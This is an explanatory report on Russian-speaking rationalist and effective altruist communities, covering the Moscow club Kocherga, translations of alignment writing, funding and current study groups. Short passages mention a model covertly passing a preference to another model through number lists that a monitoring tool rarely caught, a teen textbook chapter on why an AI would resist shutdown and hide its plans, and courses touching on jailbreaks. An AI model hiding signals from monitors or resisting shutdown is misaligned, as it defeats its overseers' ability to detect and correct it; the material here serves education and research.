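# Russian-speaking rationalist and effective altruist communities and their work on AI alignment

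## How did the Russian-speaking rationalist community begin, and what became of Kocherga?

The Russian-speaking rationalist community is a loose network of people who read, translate and discuss writing about reasoning and artificial intelligence, most of it from the English-language website LessWrong. Its members began meeting in Moscow in 2011 or 2012, and later in other Russian cities and online. Some also belong to the effective altruism movement, and some study the risks of advanced AI. From 2015 until the COVID pandemic, they had their own venue in Moscow, a club called Kocherga.

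Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI, founded LessWrong in 2009. Its core texts are the Sequences, essays on reasoning and AI that he wrote between 2006 and 2009 and later collected as *Rationality: From AI to Zombies*. The EA Forum's *Rationality community* defines the community around the site by its shared interest in cognitive bias, Bayesian epistemology (roughly, holding beliefs as probabilities and revising them on evidence) and existential risk (threats to humanity's survival or long-term prospects). Yudkowsky also wrote *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* (HPMOR), a novel-length fan fiction that attracted many readers in Russia.

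Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and argument to find where effort and money do the most good. Its members disagree about where that is, so some give to global health charities while others work on catastrophic risks. In the movement's early years, many favoured "earning to give", or taking a well-paid job in order to donate much of the salary. EA shares many people and some funders with the rationalist community, whose main interest is in thinking well, but effective altruists are expected to act on a cause.

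AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their makers or humanity intend. If designers specify a goal badly, a system that is better at reaching it can do more damage. AI safety is the wider field that studies how to prevent serious harm from AI, and it includes alignment. Yudkowsky co-founded one of the first organisations to work on alignment, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California, so readers who came to his essays for the material on bias would soon come across the argument about AI.

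### The first meetups

Most of what follows comes from one person, Vyacheslav (Slava) Matyukhin, the founder of Kocherga. Before that, he worked at Yandex, the Russian search company, when he joined the Moscow group in January 2013. His fullest account is *Rationalist Community Hub in Moscow*, which he posted on LessWrong on 25 August 2018. It was also an appeal for donations, so he had a motive to present the club well, but he was open about its losses and bad air conditioning, which makes the rest easier to believe.

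The Moscow meetups of 2011 and 2012 took place before he was involved. He named two of the organisers, a LessWrong user called Yuu and Alexey Turchin, who writes on global catastrophic risks. Yuu's own group first met in May 2012, with five people, and for a while it met in a Subway restaurant. That autumn Yuu moved the meetings from discussing theory towards exercises. One was calibration, in which people attach a confidence level to each answer in a quiz and then check whether nine in ten of the answers they called 90% certain were right.

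In January 2013 the group moved into Yandex's offices, where Matyukhin could get a room. *Moscow* (2013), an announcement for 19 January, promised a calibration session and asked people to bring problems from their own lives to solve. Matyukhin put attendance at 8–10 when he joined, while Yuu's count for early 2013 was about 13. By the middle of 2014, Matyukhin's figure was 30–40, sometimes 50. Several key members then left after what he called "some drama". The quarrel also caused the failure of the group's first attempt at a workshop modelled on those of the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a Californian organisation that teaches reasoning techniques in short intensive courses.

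By 2018 there were also regular meetups outside Moscow, in St Petersburg and Yekaterinburg. Matyukhin gave no attendance figures for either city. He found the St Petersburg group hard to measure because it had changed its approach several times.

### How Kocherga worked

At the end of 2014, Matyukhin and another member, known as Pion, decided the community needed its own place. Kocherga opened to the public in September 2015. Its name means "fireplace poker" in Russian and refers to the one Ludwig Wittgenstein supposedly brandished at Karl Popper during a philosophical argument in Cambridge.

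Kocherga was an anti-café, a type of business common in Russia in which visitors pay only for their time. The charge of 2.5 roubles a minute, about four US cents, covered tea, coffee, biscuits, board games and most events. A monthly pass cost $40–80. The club had four rooms in a semi-basement under a block of flats. The largest room held 20 people comfortably and 40 at a squeeze. Six or seven paid receptionists kept track of visitors' time.

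By the summer of 2018 Kocherga was hosting 40–50 events a month, with three to five people at the small ones and 20–30 at the large ones. Matyukhin counted about 1,000 visits a month from at least 150 different people, though some of them came only to work at a desk. Regulars often urged him to add art, history or music evenings to attract more people. He refused because he thought each popular event would make the club more like an ordinary anti-café, and he preferred to lose the income.

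The workshops were the original reason for opening Kocherga. They usually lasted two days, took 6–15 people and, by 2018, cost $320, double the earlier price. Participants learned to break a goal into the motives behind it and to imagine, before starting a plan, that it had failed and ask why (a "premortem"). They also studied expected utility and Bayes' theorem. Matyukhin said more than 150 people had graduated since 2016. He had built the course mainly from published descriptions of CFAR's techniques, without having attended a CFAR workshop. When he later obtained the CFAR handbook, he was pleased to find that it didn't contradict his course.

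### Why it needed donors

In the period for which Matyukhin published accounts, Kocherga roughly broke even in a good month but more often lost between $1,000 and $3,000. Monthly revenue ran between $6,000 and $9,000. Visitors paid $5,000–5,500 of that for their time at the club, and the rest came from workshops and other training. Costs were about $8,500 a month (his itemised list adds up to $8,700), including $3,500 for rent, $1,700 for wages and $1,000 for Matyukhin's own living expenses, since he drew no salary.

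Matyukhin paid for the opening and most of the losses himself, with a Yandex stock option bonus that he estimated at $50,000–100,000. By August 2018 that money was nearly gone, and he thought he had two or three months left. The losses were shrinking, and he believed the club could break even within a few months, but he said he had been overconfident about this in each of the two previous years.

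Kocherga struggled partly because of its business model. Matyukhin estimated that an ordinary café earns about $10 an hour from each client and an anti-café $2–2.50, while both compete for the same premises. Other anti-cafés made up the difference by cutting prices and using video games to fill their rooms with school students. Kocherga could hardly do that and remain a rationalist club, so it needed a donor to cover the shortfall, and until then that had been Matyukhin. He asked readers for $1,000 a month to improve the odds of survival, or $2,000 to be confident of it. Even with monthly donations, Kocherga could also lose its premises, because the lease ran from year to year and the landlord was trying to sell.

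Matyukhin also applied to the Centre for Effective Altruism for a community-building grant. The Centre turned him down in December 2018 but invited him to apply again. He didn't, because the next round had a cap of $150,000 and, as he explained in a comment, Kocherga might have ended up competing with the EA Russia team, a separate group. The EA Meta Fund also declined and referred him back to the Centre's community-building grants.

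The money came from the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), which makes grants for work on AI risk and other long-term concerns. In April 2019, it announced a $50,000 grant to Matyukhin as part of a round totaling $875,150. The club was losing $1,000–3,000 a month, so the grant would have kept it open for about one and a half to four years if he had spent it on nothing else. But he had also proposed to hire two more people and improve the workshops.

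In the Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2019* (2019), fund manager Oliver Habryka gave several reasons for the grant. He found the Russian community surprisingly big, which suggested to him that its organisers were competent. Its members had translated the Sequences and HPMOR, and Kocherga's culture seemed to him to value careful thinking. He also expected that, on the problems he felt able to judge, the vast majority of intellectual progress would happen in English, so he wanted talented people and ideas to flow from Russia to the existing groups and hoped the grant would help.

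He also had doubts. He did not know of any major insights or unusually talented people from the Russian community, though he attributed much of that to the language barrier. He worried that closer ties to EA would weaken Kocherga's focus on good reasoning, as he thought had happened in some local and student groups. He wanted to talk to the organisers and learn more about how the community worked before making more grants of this kind.

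Habryka was too generous in describing Kocherga as "financially self-sustaining", which he gave as evidence of the team's skill. Matyukhin's accounts from eight months earlier show that the club depended on its founder's savings. In the passage of the application that Habryka quoted, the team asked for help with current expenses "until we become profitable on our own". They had kept the club open for over three years on modest and falling losses, which is a fair achievement for a club in a basement.

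### How much of this concerned AI

The programmes suggest that the meetups paid rather little attention to artificial intelligence. For the meetup of 22 June 2014, near the peak of the Yandex period, *Moscow meet up* (2014) listed talks on paradoxes, nootropics (drugs meant to improve thinking), modes of discussion and extraterrestrial intelligence, followed by Fallacymania, a game members had invented about logical fallacies. It listed nothing on artificial intelligence.

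A typical week at Kocherga in 2018, as Matyukhin set it out, was similar:

- Monday: practice in premortems, and a mathematics seminar on combinatorics
- Tuesday: "street epistemology", a method of questioning someone about the grounds for a belief
- Wednesday: a visiting speaker from a project called Health & Help, then games
- Thursday: practice in nonviolent communication
- Friday: a reading club for the Sequences
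- Saturday: a talk on cognitive reappraisal, a way of managing emotions
- Sunday: the LessWrong meetup, with topics such as CFAR's checklist of habits, Keynesian economics and decision theory

None of these was an AI event. The reading club came closest, since Yudkowsky's essays often return to AI. Decision theory was also relevant, because MIRI studied it for alignment. AI risk was on the fringe of the programme. Soon after the club opened, for example, Matyukhin scheduled a talk by Turchin on global risks. Still, someone could have gone every day for a week and heard about alignment only in conversation with other visitors.

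Matyukhin and others in the community held a few EA meetups in 2016, found that introductory talks soon went stale, and put together a core team of five or six. They translated parts of the *EA Handbook*, an introduction to the movement, but then some of them began to doubt that translating it was wise. The underlying disagreement was about what an EA group in Russia was for. Most of those who thought AI safety was the only cause that mattered wanted to study mathematics and computer science and eventually move abroad to work for MIRI or a similar organization. Others replied that people could do useful work without being hardcore rationalists, and that the group should take up local causes, or at least not discourage them. Earning to give might have united the two sides, but it had little appeal on Russian salaries.

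The team fizzled out, which Matyukhin blamed on a lack of time, shared vision and organisational capacity. The split over AI also seems to have mattered, because the people most convinced of the cause were planning to leave, and the local group had little to gain from members whose best option was a job in California. Some EA activity continued at the club. *All of Slava Matyukhin's Comments + Replies* describes a timetable from about the end of 2016 that kept every third Sunday for EA meetups, and *Kocherga's leaflet* reports that in February 2019 the club was giving a leaflet on rationality and EA to people who came to collect their printed copies of HPMOR. Matyukhin thought the movement in Russia lacked an organiser more than it lacked money, and that one person with managerial skills and ten hours a week could have made it much more active.

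In 2018, the closest to such a person was Alexey Ivanov in St Petersburg. He looked after the Russian EA resources online and organised introductory talks, as well as meetups on AI safety, which were not on Kocherga's weekly schedule.

In the summer of 2018, a representative of the Russian EA society interviewed Ash Vardanian at a LessWrong meetup in that city, on the campus of ITMO University. Vardanian, an engineer who builds high-performance software for machine learning, was about to attend the Human-Aligned AI Summer School in Prague. Vardanian (2025) later published a machine translation of the interview. The interviewer, who had plainly read the alignment literature, asked about Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and the well-known research paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. The interviewer also asked whether someone was more likely to build an AI to do harm or to give an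 AI a good task that it would carry out destructively.

Vardanian thought the question pointless. He argued that a weaker mind cannot understand a stronger one, so nobody can guess what a strong AI would do and there is no sense in fearing it. Alignment researchers often start from the same premise but conclude that developers should make such a system safe before switching it on. Vardanian worried more about weaker AI in the hands of states, religions and businesses that want more power. He doubted that oversight bodies would help and preferred a high barrier to entry. He considered AI more powerful than nuclear energy, and said that nobody lets an intern at a nuclear plant play with the buttons. Asked what he planned to do in AI safety, he said he would go on working on AI itself.

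This is only one interview, and Vardanian may not have been typical of the people in the room. But it shows that by 2018 someone in the Russian EA society could question an engineer competently about alignment, and that an engineer could be going to an alignment summer school without accepting its central worry.

Matyukhin claimed only an indirect effect for Kocherga. He thought the club probably increased the number of people who went on to EA, to AI safety or to the United States, but said this was hard to measure. Habryka argued for the grant mainly because he hoped for much the same effect. He saw some opportunities that only people in Russia or Russian speakers could take, including policy work on alignment, but said he had a hard time evaluating this domain. In the part of the application he quoted, the word "alignment" appears once, in reference to the danger of recruiting people who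 call themselves effective altruists without sharing the movement's virtues.

### The end of the club

Some of the Moscow community's activity took place outside Kocherga. In August 2019, while the club was still open, *Moscow LW meetup in "Nauchka" library* (2019) invited people to six hours of games at a public library across town. The group did not depend entirely on the venue, and it continued for a while after Kocherga closed.

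The venue closed during the pandemic. Matyukhin has not said whether money was the cause, but the business was vulnerable because most of its income came from charging visitors by the minute for time spent in its basement. Activities continued online for about two years. The reading club was still running after the spring lockdowns. Its shared notes, Kocherga's *Эссе с LessWrong* ("Essays from LessWrong"), have an entry for 17 August 2020 on an essay about civility by the blogger Scott Alexander. Under each essay, members wrote what they would now do differently, what they had not understood and what they disagreed with.

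Matyukhin left Russia after it launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. In his words, the project was "mostly dead since then".

Matyukhin gave this account in a short reply under his own retrospective, to a reader who noted that the last comment was six years old and asked whether Kocherga was still active. The earlier discussion dates from the weeks after August 2018, so the exchange probably took place in the second half of 2024 or soon after. Matyukhin answered "Nope" and wrote that the team had shut down the last of the chats and archived the website a few months before. He sometimes thought of writing a proper post-mortem but was not sure he ever would.

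## What alignment writing has been translated into Russian, and is translation worth the effort?

The volunteer-run site lesswrong.ru, which publishes translations from LessWrong and related sources, is still online after Kocherga's closure. Over more than a decade, Russian speakers have translated several of the standard introductions to alignment. Many worked unpaid and anonymously, so it is easier to find the translations than to learn who made them.

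### From the Sequences to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

The biggest early project was translating the Sequences, whose collected edition is called *Рациональность: от ИИ до зомби* in Russian. LiveLib, a Russian site where readers catalogue and review books, describes it as a collection of 333 essays and classes the Russian text as an amateur translation.

Other early translations dealt with AI more directly. Luke Muehlhauser, a former head of MIRI, wrote *Facing the Intelligence Explosion*, a short introduction to the dangers of machines smarter than people. The book's website has an incomplete Russian translation. Its bibliography (*Библиография*) has a title and a line of apology in Russian, but the list itself is entirely in English. Nick Bostrom, who wrote *Superintelligence*, has a Russian text on friendly AI on his website.

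Volunteers also translated *Smarter Than Us*, Stuart Armstrong's short book on the same subject. The organiser then posted *Russian native speakers wanted as editors (translating “Smarter Than Us”)* to find people who had not worked on the translation to check it. Each applicant had to translate the synopsis as a test.

MIRI seems to have been involved in some of this early work. The organiser of another project, who used an email address at MIRI's domain, asked native speakers to spend an hour or two reading a translated sequence. In the second appeal, *Native Russian speakers wanted (for proofreading LW texts, again)*, the organiser declined to name the text in advance or show readers each other's comments, so that neither would influence their opinion.

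Most of the later translations are entirely about AI. One is Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside's *Обзор катастрофических рисков ИИ*, the Russian version of their 2023 survey of catastrophic AI risks, which divides the risks into malicious use, competitive races, accidents in organisations and AI systems that escape human control. Its 147 references are still in English on lesswrong.ru, and the page listing them names no translator. Translators have also worked on the alignment articles from Arbital, a reference site where Yudkowsky explained the field's concepts one by one.

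Most recently, the LessWrong user Tapatakt has been translating into Russian the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). In the book, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, argue that superhuman AI would kill everyone if anybody built it with present methods. The supplement is long and answers readers' questions chapter by chapter.

The book's website also has a Russian version, titled *Если кто-то его сделает, все умрут*. There does not seem to be a Russian print edition. MIRI's *Пресс-кит* ("Press kit") on the Russian site has cover images of only the American and British hardbacks. This is weak evidence, because much of the kit is artwork from the English-language launch, and the endorsements are still in English.

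Some translators, like Kocherga's EA team before them, worked more on effective altruism than on alignment. Mikhail Samin, who organised the printing of HPMOR in Russian, wrote in his profile that he and others were arranging a translation of the "Key Ideas" series by 80,000 Hours, an effective altruist career-advice organisation.

### What lesswrong.ru publishes in 2026

The site's volunteers have translated mainly from LessWrong and Scott Alexander's blogs, according to LessWrong's *Translations Into Other Languages*, a wiki page that Samin edited in February 2023. As of 2026, the site also has a great deal of new untranslated text, because LessWrong.ru's *Сборщик RSS-лент* ("RSS feed collector") automatically copies full posts from the English site and adds a Russian label and date.

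On the evening of 29 October 2026, for example, the collector picked up two posts in less than an hour and a half. One was about whether cheap, reliable lie detectors would help the public more than they would help people in power. The other described an experiment in which a tool for reading a language model's internal states rarely detected a preference for owls that one model was passing to another through lists of numbers. Both posts are entirely in English, so they don't help readers who need a translation.

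The human translations are separate from this feed, and the site asks readers to rate their quality. Nobody had voted on the survey's list of references. The feed shows that the site's software is running, but not how much the translators are producing, so anyone who judged lesswrong.ru by how often new text appears would overestimate their output.

### Who pays

Translation of the early texts seems to have been mostly unpaid. The appeals for editors and proofreaders offered thanks and a finished PDF. Samin wrote that a startup he owned gave him enough income to concentrate on EA projects.

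The Long-Term Future Fund, which had supported Kocherga, reportedly also gave $13,000 to Maksim Vymenets in January 2022, but this grant is unconfirmed. The fund's small grants tend to have little public record. The round before that date paid about $2.1 million to 34 grantees, and in *December 2021*, Bergal, Habryka and colleagues said that future reports would probably describe most grants in a single sentence. EA Funds, which ran the fund, has since closed it and opened a Transformative AI Fund in its place, as it announced in *The Long-Term Future Fund has closed*.

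Much more money came from Open Philanthropy, a large American grantmaker that has funded much AI safety work. In *Open Phil is seeking bilingual people to help translate web content*, published in August 2022, Rose and Waldmann (2022) offered to pay people to translate material on AI safety, effective altruism and related subjects. Applicants could translate the texts themselves or hire professionals and check their work. Rose and Waldmann preferred the second option, because one reviewer can handle the output of several translators.

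They had some evidence that hired translators would be good enough. An Open Philanthropy intern had supervised professional translators and bilingual effective altruists translating into Portuguese, then judged the translations without knowing who had produced each one. The best translations from each group were about equally good. Rose and Waldmann pointed out that the sample was small and there was only one judge.

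The programme soon stopped suiting the kind of volunteer who had built up the Russian collection. At first it accepted people who could spare five hours a week. The minimum rose to 20 hours in March 2023, and in November 2023 the funder stopped making part-time grants to individuals, after awarding about 40 worth some $950,000 in total. From then on it wanted people who would work full-time for at least half a year, set up an organisation and pay contractors. The funder said its staff had too little time to manage so many small grants.

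By April 2025, Open Philanthropy said it had spent about $1,766,000 on translation. It named organisations it had funded for translation into French, Portuguese, Norwegian, German, Japanese and Vietnamese. It listed Russian only among 13 languages for which it had paid "individual contributors". It didn't name them or give the amount for each language, so it is unclear how much went to Russian.

### A long sentence and a two-week pause

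Tapatakt's posts on LessWrong describe the work of translation in unusual detail. While translating the supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, Tapatakt complained about the length of its sentences. The first example, from a page Tapatakt had just finished, was a single sentence containing a point about natural selection, the fact that fewer people now die of hunger and injury, and the conclusion that most of modern medicine treats parts of the body that go wrong by themselves. Tapatakt split it into three sentences in Russian.

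The second example, which Tapatakt admitted was more cherry-picked, is a sentence of more than 100 words. The reader has to hold five suppositions in mind before reaching its point: that researchers have studied an immature AI in depth, decoded its mind, developed a theory of how it works, tested the theory on examples, and used it to predict how the AI will change when it becomes superintelligent and could take over the world. The point is that even then, the researchers are relying on an untested theory to predict the result of an experiment that nobody has run.

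Tapatakt changed the opening "if" to "imagine", gave each of the five steps its own sentence, and started a sixth with "even then". This keeps the whole argument but lets the reader take in one step at a time, and "even then" makes clear that the conclusion holds after all the steps have succeeded. Tapatakt's English translation of the new version for LessWrong repeated "you" a lot, which is less of a problem in Russian because the pronoun can usually be left out. Another user then removed most of the repetitions from the English.

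Tapatakt asked a language model and learned that English is, if anything, less tolerant of very long sentences than Russian, so the improvement had little to do with Russian. Tapatakt suspected that much AI safety writing has the same fault, and half-jokingly proposed translating everything Yudkowsky has written into Basic English. Someone replied that they were already doing this with the Arbital articles. Another user thought the long sentences were bad for the general public but good for educated people who like to think of themselves as very smart.

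The other example is a mistake that Tapatakt made. In 2026 OpenAI published a notice about a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training by reward) on its latest models intended for deployment. Tapatakt misread this as a promise with a loophole that would let the company keep training any model it did not intend to deploy, and mocked it on LessWrong. A correction followed. Tapatakt had copied the words from the English notice but had taken their meaning from the Russian version, which looked like unedited machine translation.

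The Russian version had *мы на две недели приостановили обучение*, literally "we for two weeks suspended training". Each word is correct, but together they suggest to a Russian reader that the company has just stopped training and will start again in two weeks. The verb *приостановили* is perfective, the form for a completed act whose result usually still holds, and *на две недели* gives the intended length of the suspension. OpenAI's English text was about two weeks that had already passed. A human editor could have prevented the confusion by adding a date or using the imperfective form of the verb, which would suggest that the pause was over.

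The difference matters in a text like this because people can hold a company to a promise about the future in a way they can't with a report about the past. Tapatakt closed by remarking that OpenAI was "technically clear" if only the English version counts as a commitment.

### Do the readers need it?

The main objection to these translations is that anyone able to contribute to alignment already reads English. Its best-informed advocate is a software developer who spent more than a year translating the Sequences into Slovak. Friends had warned him that people who are serious about rationality read English anyway, but he hoped for exceptions among the very young and people who are bad at languages. Some people shared the translation on social networks, but nothing else happened. He knew of about five people in Slovakia who were interested in rationality, and they had all read the essays in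 English.

When Tapatakt was planning new material on AI safety for Russian speakers, the Slovak translator warned that the number of people who can debate the subject but struggle with English might be "very small, possibly zero". Another user agreed, saying that in their experience most university students knew English well enough, especially the most productive ones.

The Slovak case is discouraging, but it is weaker evidence about Russian than it seems, partly because Slovak has only about five million native speakers, while well over 200 million people speak Russian. One participant in an earlier discussion thought that the Russian translations of the Sequences and HPMOR had had a "pretty reasonable impact", and suggested that a translation may only become useful above a certain number of potential readers. The Slovak translator's way of measuring his results was also flawed. He could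 count the people who came to meetups, who had found the community through the English-language internet, but he would have missed anyone who read a few essays in Slovak and stayed at home.

He also asked how many active rationalists in Russia spoke fluent English, and how many of those who had read the Sequences had read them in English. He guessed that both figures were above 75%. If he was right about the second, up to a quarter of the readers used the translation, which would be a decent result for volunteers. But this was only a guess, and active members are the people most likely to have good English.

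The best reply to the objection came from one user, who pointed out that people who know English well may still prefer their own language when they are not working, which is probably when they are most open to reading about AI safety. Tapatakt's mistake over OpenAI's notice fits this rather well. Tapatakt translates difficult English prose and argues on an English-language forum, but still relied on the Russian page for the meaning of an important announcement.

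Some people with poor English also want to take part. A Russian speaker who admitted to not knowing English well wrote *A critique of Soares' “4 background claims”* and used GPT to translate it for LessWrong. The article attacks the premises from which Soares argues that AI is an urgent problem, after a friend called Slava had challenged the writer to show exactly where they fail. This is one counter-example to "possibly zero", but it gives the translators little support because a machine did the translating.

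Machine translation weakens the case for human translators, since a reader can now get a usable Russian version of almost any post within seconds. One LessWrong user responded to the Basic English proposal by calling it a cause that language models could "just solve". People are still needed to choose the texts, rewrite the ones that are hard to follow, and catch errors like the one about the pause. Rose and Waldmann made part of this argument in 2022, when they compared a translator to a miniature copy of the author who can look back over ten or a hundred essays and pick the one that turned out best. A translation also deserves more credit for reaching its readers when their language has little other material, because they would have been less likely to find the ideas elsewhere.

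They recognised the weak points in their comparison. Someone has to bring a translation to readers' attention, and people without English may struggle to act on their interest, since most of the jobs and events are in English-speaking places. A Russian text can make someone want to join the English-speaking groups, as Habryka had hoped Russians would, but that person still has to learn English.

Some effective altruists worried instead that a hurried translation could do harm. Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours argued in 2018 that most translation should wait, and that groups should start by talking in person to a few people with key expertise. Rose and Waldmann accepted this for languages in which politics makes outreach delicate, but not for French, Spanish or Japanese. They did not say which group Russian belonged to, but they included it in their list of languages in which they wanted more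 translations, six months after the invasion of Ukraine began.

### A textbook for fifteen-year-olds

Even the Slovak translator made an exception for clever children, whose English may not yet be good enough. Another user replied that these children already had HPMOR in Russian. In *I with the help of a few more people am planning to create*, Tapatakt described plans for something more direct, a textbook that a smart pupil of 15 or 16 could read and that might encourage them to go into alignment. It grew out of an extracurricular course Tapatakt was teaching to several pupils.

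Tapatakt assumed that these readers could program a little, since Russian schools are supposed to teach it, and could grasp the idea of a derivative without knowing calculus. The book was to contain as few technical details as possible and nothing likely to go out of date within four or five years. It was meant to teach pupils the vocabulary of AI safety so that they could read other texts in the field. Tapatakt also intended to have a professional translator produce an English edition, which would have been a rare case of alignment writing being translated from Russian into English.

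The team posted one test chapter in English, probably the second of the planned book, with AI-generated pictures. It begins with the orthogonality thesis, the claim that any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. The chapter argues that understanding a value is different from adopting it. A modern Egyptian may study ancient Egypt for years without feeling any urge to sacrifice to Horus. Similarly, a very intelligent AI could understand exactly what people care about without caring about it itself.

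The chapter then turns to the difficulty of telling an AI what to want. It introduces Goodhart's law, that a measure stops tracking what people want once they optimise for it, with examples familiar to Russian pupils. In one, a Soviet shoe factory makes only children's sandals because the planners count pairs per piece of leather. In another, a standardised school exam produces pupils who are good at the exam. In the exercise that follows, readers imagine a utopia, choose something it has plenty of, such as happiness, and invent a horrible world that has just as much of it. They add a second measure to rule that world out, invent another horrible world that passes both tests, and repeat this until they tire of it.

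The last part explains why an AI with almost any goal would have reason to stay switched on, gather resources and hide its plans. It ends with corrigibility, the property of letting people shut a system down or change its goals. The chapter also explains, as short introductions often don't, that teaching the AI that being switched off is good would not work, because the AI would then try to get people to switch it off.

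All this is clear and often funny, but the chapter isn't always correct, which was the first item on the team's list of requirements. It describes an American scientist who in 1976 bred predatory insects with the fewest offspring and ended up with cannibals. This is presumably Michael Wade's experiment on flour beetles, but Wade was studying selection between groups, so he selected whole colonies with low numbers, not individual insects with few young.

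Tapatakt also worried about doing harm by oversimplifying, and asked LessWrong for cases in which bad communication had damaged its own cause. Examples included anti-war films that boosted recruitment and prison visits that made young offenders more likely to commit crimes. Tapatakt concluded that it was important to avoid making the bad thing look cool. The Slovak translator gave the example of warning teenagers not to put a light bulb in their mouth, which leads some of them to try it. He thought AI was a safer subject because hardly anyone could try to destroy humanity.

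The textbook does not seem to have progressed past the test chapter. By the time Yudkowsky and Soares's book came out in 2025, Tapatakt was translating their supplement instead.

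## Where do Russian speakers discuss and study AI risk now?

The Monoid AI Safety Hub in Moscow teaches AI safety in Russian for free, in person and online. Most discussion of AI risk among Russian speakers takes place on Telegram, a messaging service that has channels, where authors post to subscribers, and chats, where all members can write.

### Monoid

With Kocherga closed, Monoid is probably the closest thing the Moscow community has to its own venue, though it focuses much more narrowly on AI than the club did. Alignment Ecosystem Development's *In-person AI safety communities*, a directory volunteers maintain for AISafety.com, describes Monoid as a place to discuss mathematics and AI safety. LessWrong's *Monoid AI Safety Hub* mentions study groups, technical courses, workshops and meetups.

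Slava Meriton heads Monoid, organises events and does independent research in "conceptual AI safety", the part of the field that tries to clarify the problem before anyone runs experiments on it. It is unclear when Monoid began, but its spring 2026 course was its seventh, so it has probably existed for at least a couple of years. It is also unclear who funds it. Monoid AI Safety Hub's *Announcement* of that course names six people who worked on the curriculum, exercises and quizzes, but no funder.

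Monoid has kept some of the rationalists' social customs. On 21 December 2025 it held a secular winter solstice, a midwinter ceremony that American rationalists devised. The evening's theme was human values, which Monoid's *Moscow Secular Winter Solstice 2025* described as "the very thing that a 'good' strong AI should be aligned with". It raised the questions of where values come from and whether anything can be good for everyone. These old philosophical questions are also a practical difficulty for alignment, since a developer who wants an AI to follow human values has to decide whose values those are.

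### The course on evaluations

The seventh course was Monoid's first to focus on evaluations, or "evals", which test what an AI model can do and what it tends to do. To test whether a model will help with a cyberattack, for example, an evaluator writes a set of tasks, decides which tools the model may use, runs it many times and grades the results, and each step requires judgement. A model may fail because it lacks the ability, because the instructions were confusing, or because it declined to try, and the score alone doesn't show which.

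Monoid scheduled the course for 14 March to 21 June 2026 and expected to enrol 100–150 people. Participants could attend in Moscow or online and had to apply by 28 February. The schedule included five weeks of study and five of project work.

Monoid AI Safety Hub based its course partly on *We Need a Science of Evals*, by the evaluation researchers Marius Hobbhahn and Jérémy Scheurer. They were concerned that people had begun to rely on evaluations for important decisions before the methods were mature enough. The course therefore gave equal weight to running evaluations and to examining what they measure, the reasons for measuring it that way and the assumptions involved.

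In the study phase, participants worked each week in Colab notebooks, which combine explanations with code they could run. Most exercises used Inspect AI, free software from the UK's AI Security Institute for building and running evaluations. Participants also took quizzes on a platform that Sergej Kudrjashov and Jamilya Erkenova had built for the purpose, and kept a research journal in which they had to explain the technical and conceptual choices they had made in their notebooks. The journal is a sensible addition, because people can easily get a result from a notebook without understanding what it means.

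During the project phase, each participant had a mentor who worked on evaluations or in a related area of AI safety. Mentors could propose projects, or participants could choose from a published list of more than 100 open problems. Monoid wanted the results to be useful beyond giving participants practice.

Monoid does not seem to have published how many people enrolled or finished, or the results of their projects. The nearest comparison is AI Safety Collab, an international programme that gives local groups a curriculum and trains their discussion leaders. It reported in 2025 that 63% of participants in its earlier rounds had completed the course. At that rate, if 100–150 people started Monoid's course, about 63–95 would have finished. The actual number may well be lower, since Monoid's course was more technical and asked everyone to do a project, which is optional in the international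 programme.

HSE University in Russia has a 2025/26 elective on the security of large language models that covers some of the same material. It deals with jailbreaks (ways of getting a model to ignore its restrictions) and attacks on AI agents. It presents alignment as one means of protecting a model, and one of its topics combines "Technical AI Safety" with methods for interpreting a model's internal workings. Students learn to defend a system against people who would misuse it, while Monoid's participants also have to consider that the system itself may be dangerous.

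### The Telegram groups

Alignment Ecosystem Development lists at least six Russian-language groups besides Monoid, all of them on Telegram. Its directory gave these ratings on 30 March 2026:

| Group | What it is for | Activity |
|---|---|---|
| Start in AI Safety | Courses, events, fellowships and grants for people entering the field | Very active |
| Минимизаторы скрепок ("Paperclip Minimizers") | Proposing projects and finding people to work on them | Active |
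| MiriY | "Medium-effort" discussion of AI safety | Active |
| Читаем "Rationality from AI to Zombies" ("Reading…") | Reading the Sequences, with regular video meetings | Active |
| AGI: риски, этика, теории сознания и агентности ("AGI: risks, ethics, theories of consciousness and agency") | Discussion of the safety of artificial general intelligence | Semi-active |
| Чат о ГПиМРМ ("Chat about HPMOR") | Talk among HPMOR readers, sometimes about AI safety | Semi-active |

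The directory rates Monoid "very active". It doesn't explain its ratings, but it marks several groups in other countries as inactive, so being listed doesn't guarantee a good rating. The reading group, which meets on Google Meet, continues something Kocherga used to do in the basement on Friday evenings.

Paperclip Minimizers takes its name from Nick Bostrom's imagined AI that is told to make paperclips and turns everything it can reach into them. Anyone in the chat can suggest a project or look for collaborators, and the group has organised lectures, conferences and reading groups. Some time after the summer of 2024, it completed an eight-week course with an optional four weeks of projects, as part of AI Safety Collab. The French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) includes the course in *AI Safety Courses*, a list of groups that have taught from its free textbook, the AI Safety Atlas. To get a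 certificate, participants in such courses usually have to attend at least 80% of the sessions, read the textbook and hand in a final project.

By 2026 there were at least two organised ways to study AI safety in Russian, one using an international syllabus and the other Monoid's own.

MiriY is more of a place to argue. According to the directory, its mood swings between doom and "undoom", and it has no connection with MIRI despite its name. Tapatakt's posts on LessWrong describe, for example, how two members drew the chat's attention to *AI People*, a Prague studio's computer game whose characters run on AI. The studio had advertised it with a video in which the characters beg players not to turn the game off. In response to the obvious worry about the characters, the studio said they exist on a digital substrate, which is fundamentally different from a biological one.

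Tapatakt took the matter to LessWrong, and did not think current models were sentient but thought it "utterly insane and evil" to argue that tormenting a mind is acceptable because the mind is digital. Another user defended the studio by saying that players would decide how to treat the characters, and asked how anyone would know when upgrades to the game had created a real problem. The exchange left that question open, but it shows that ideas spread from the Russian chats to the English forum as well as in the other direction.

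Channels depend more on a single author. *The hard bits* is written in a mixture of Russian and English, often within one sentence. Between the autumn of 2024 and January 2025, its author posted a map of organisations working on AI governance, George Pólya's advice on solving mathematical problems, and a link to a chatbot that plays Yudkowsky and tries to avoid selling the user any computing power. Readers who failed to persuade it could practise on Gandalf, a game in which players try to get a model to reveal a password. The channel also carried notices for people who wanted to do research, including one for the tenth AI Safety Camp, an online programme in which teams work on chosen projects for three months. The camp had a record 32 projects that year, and the author identified the eleventh on the list as "us".

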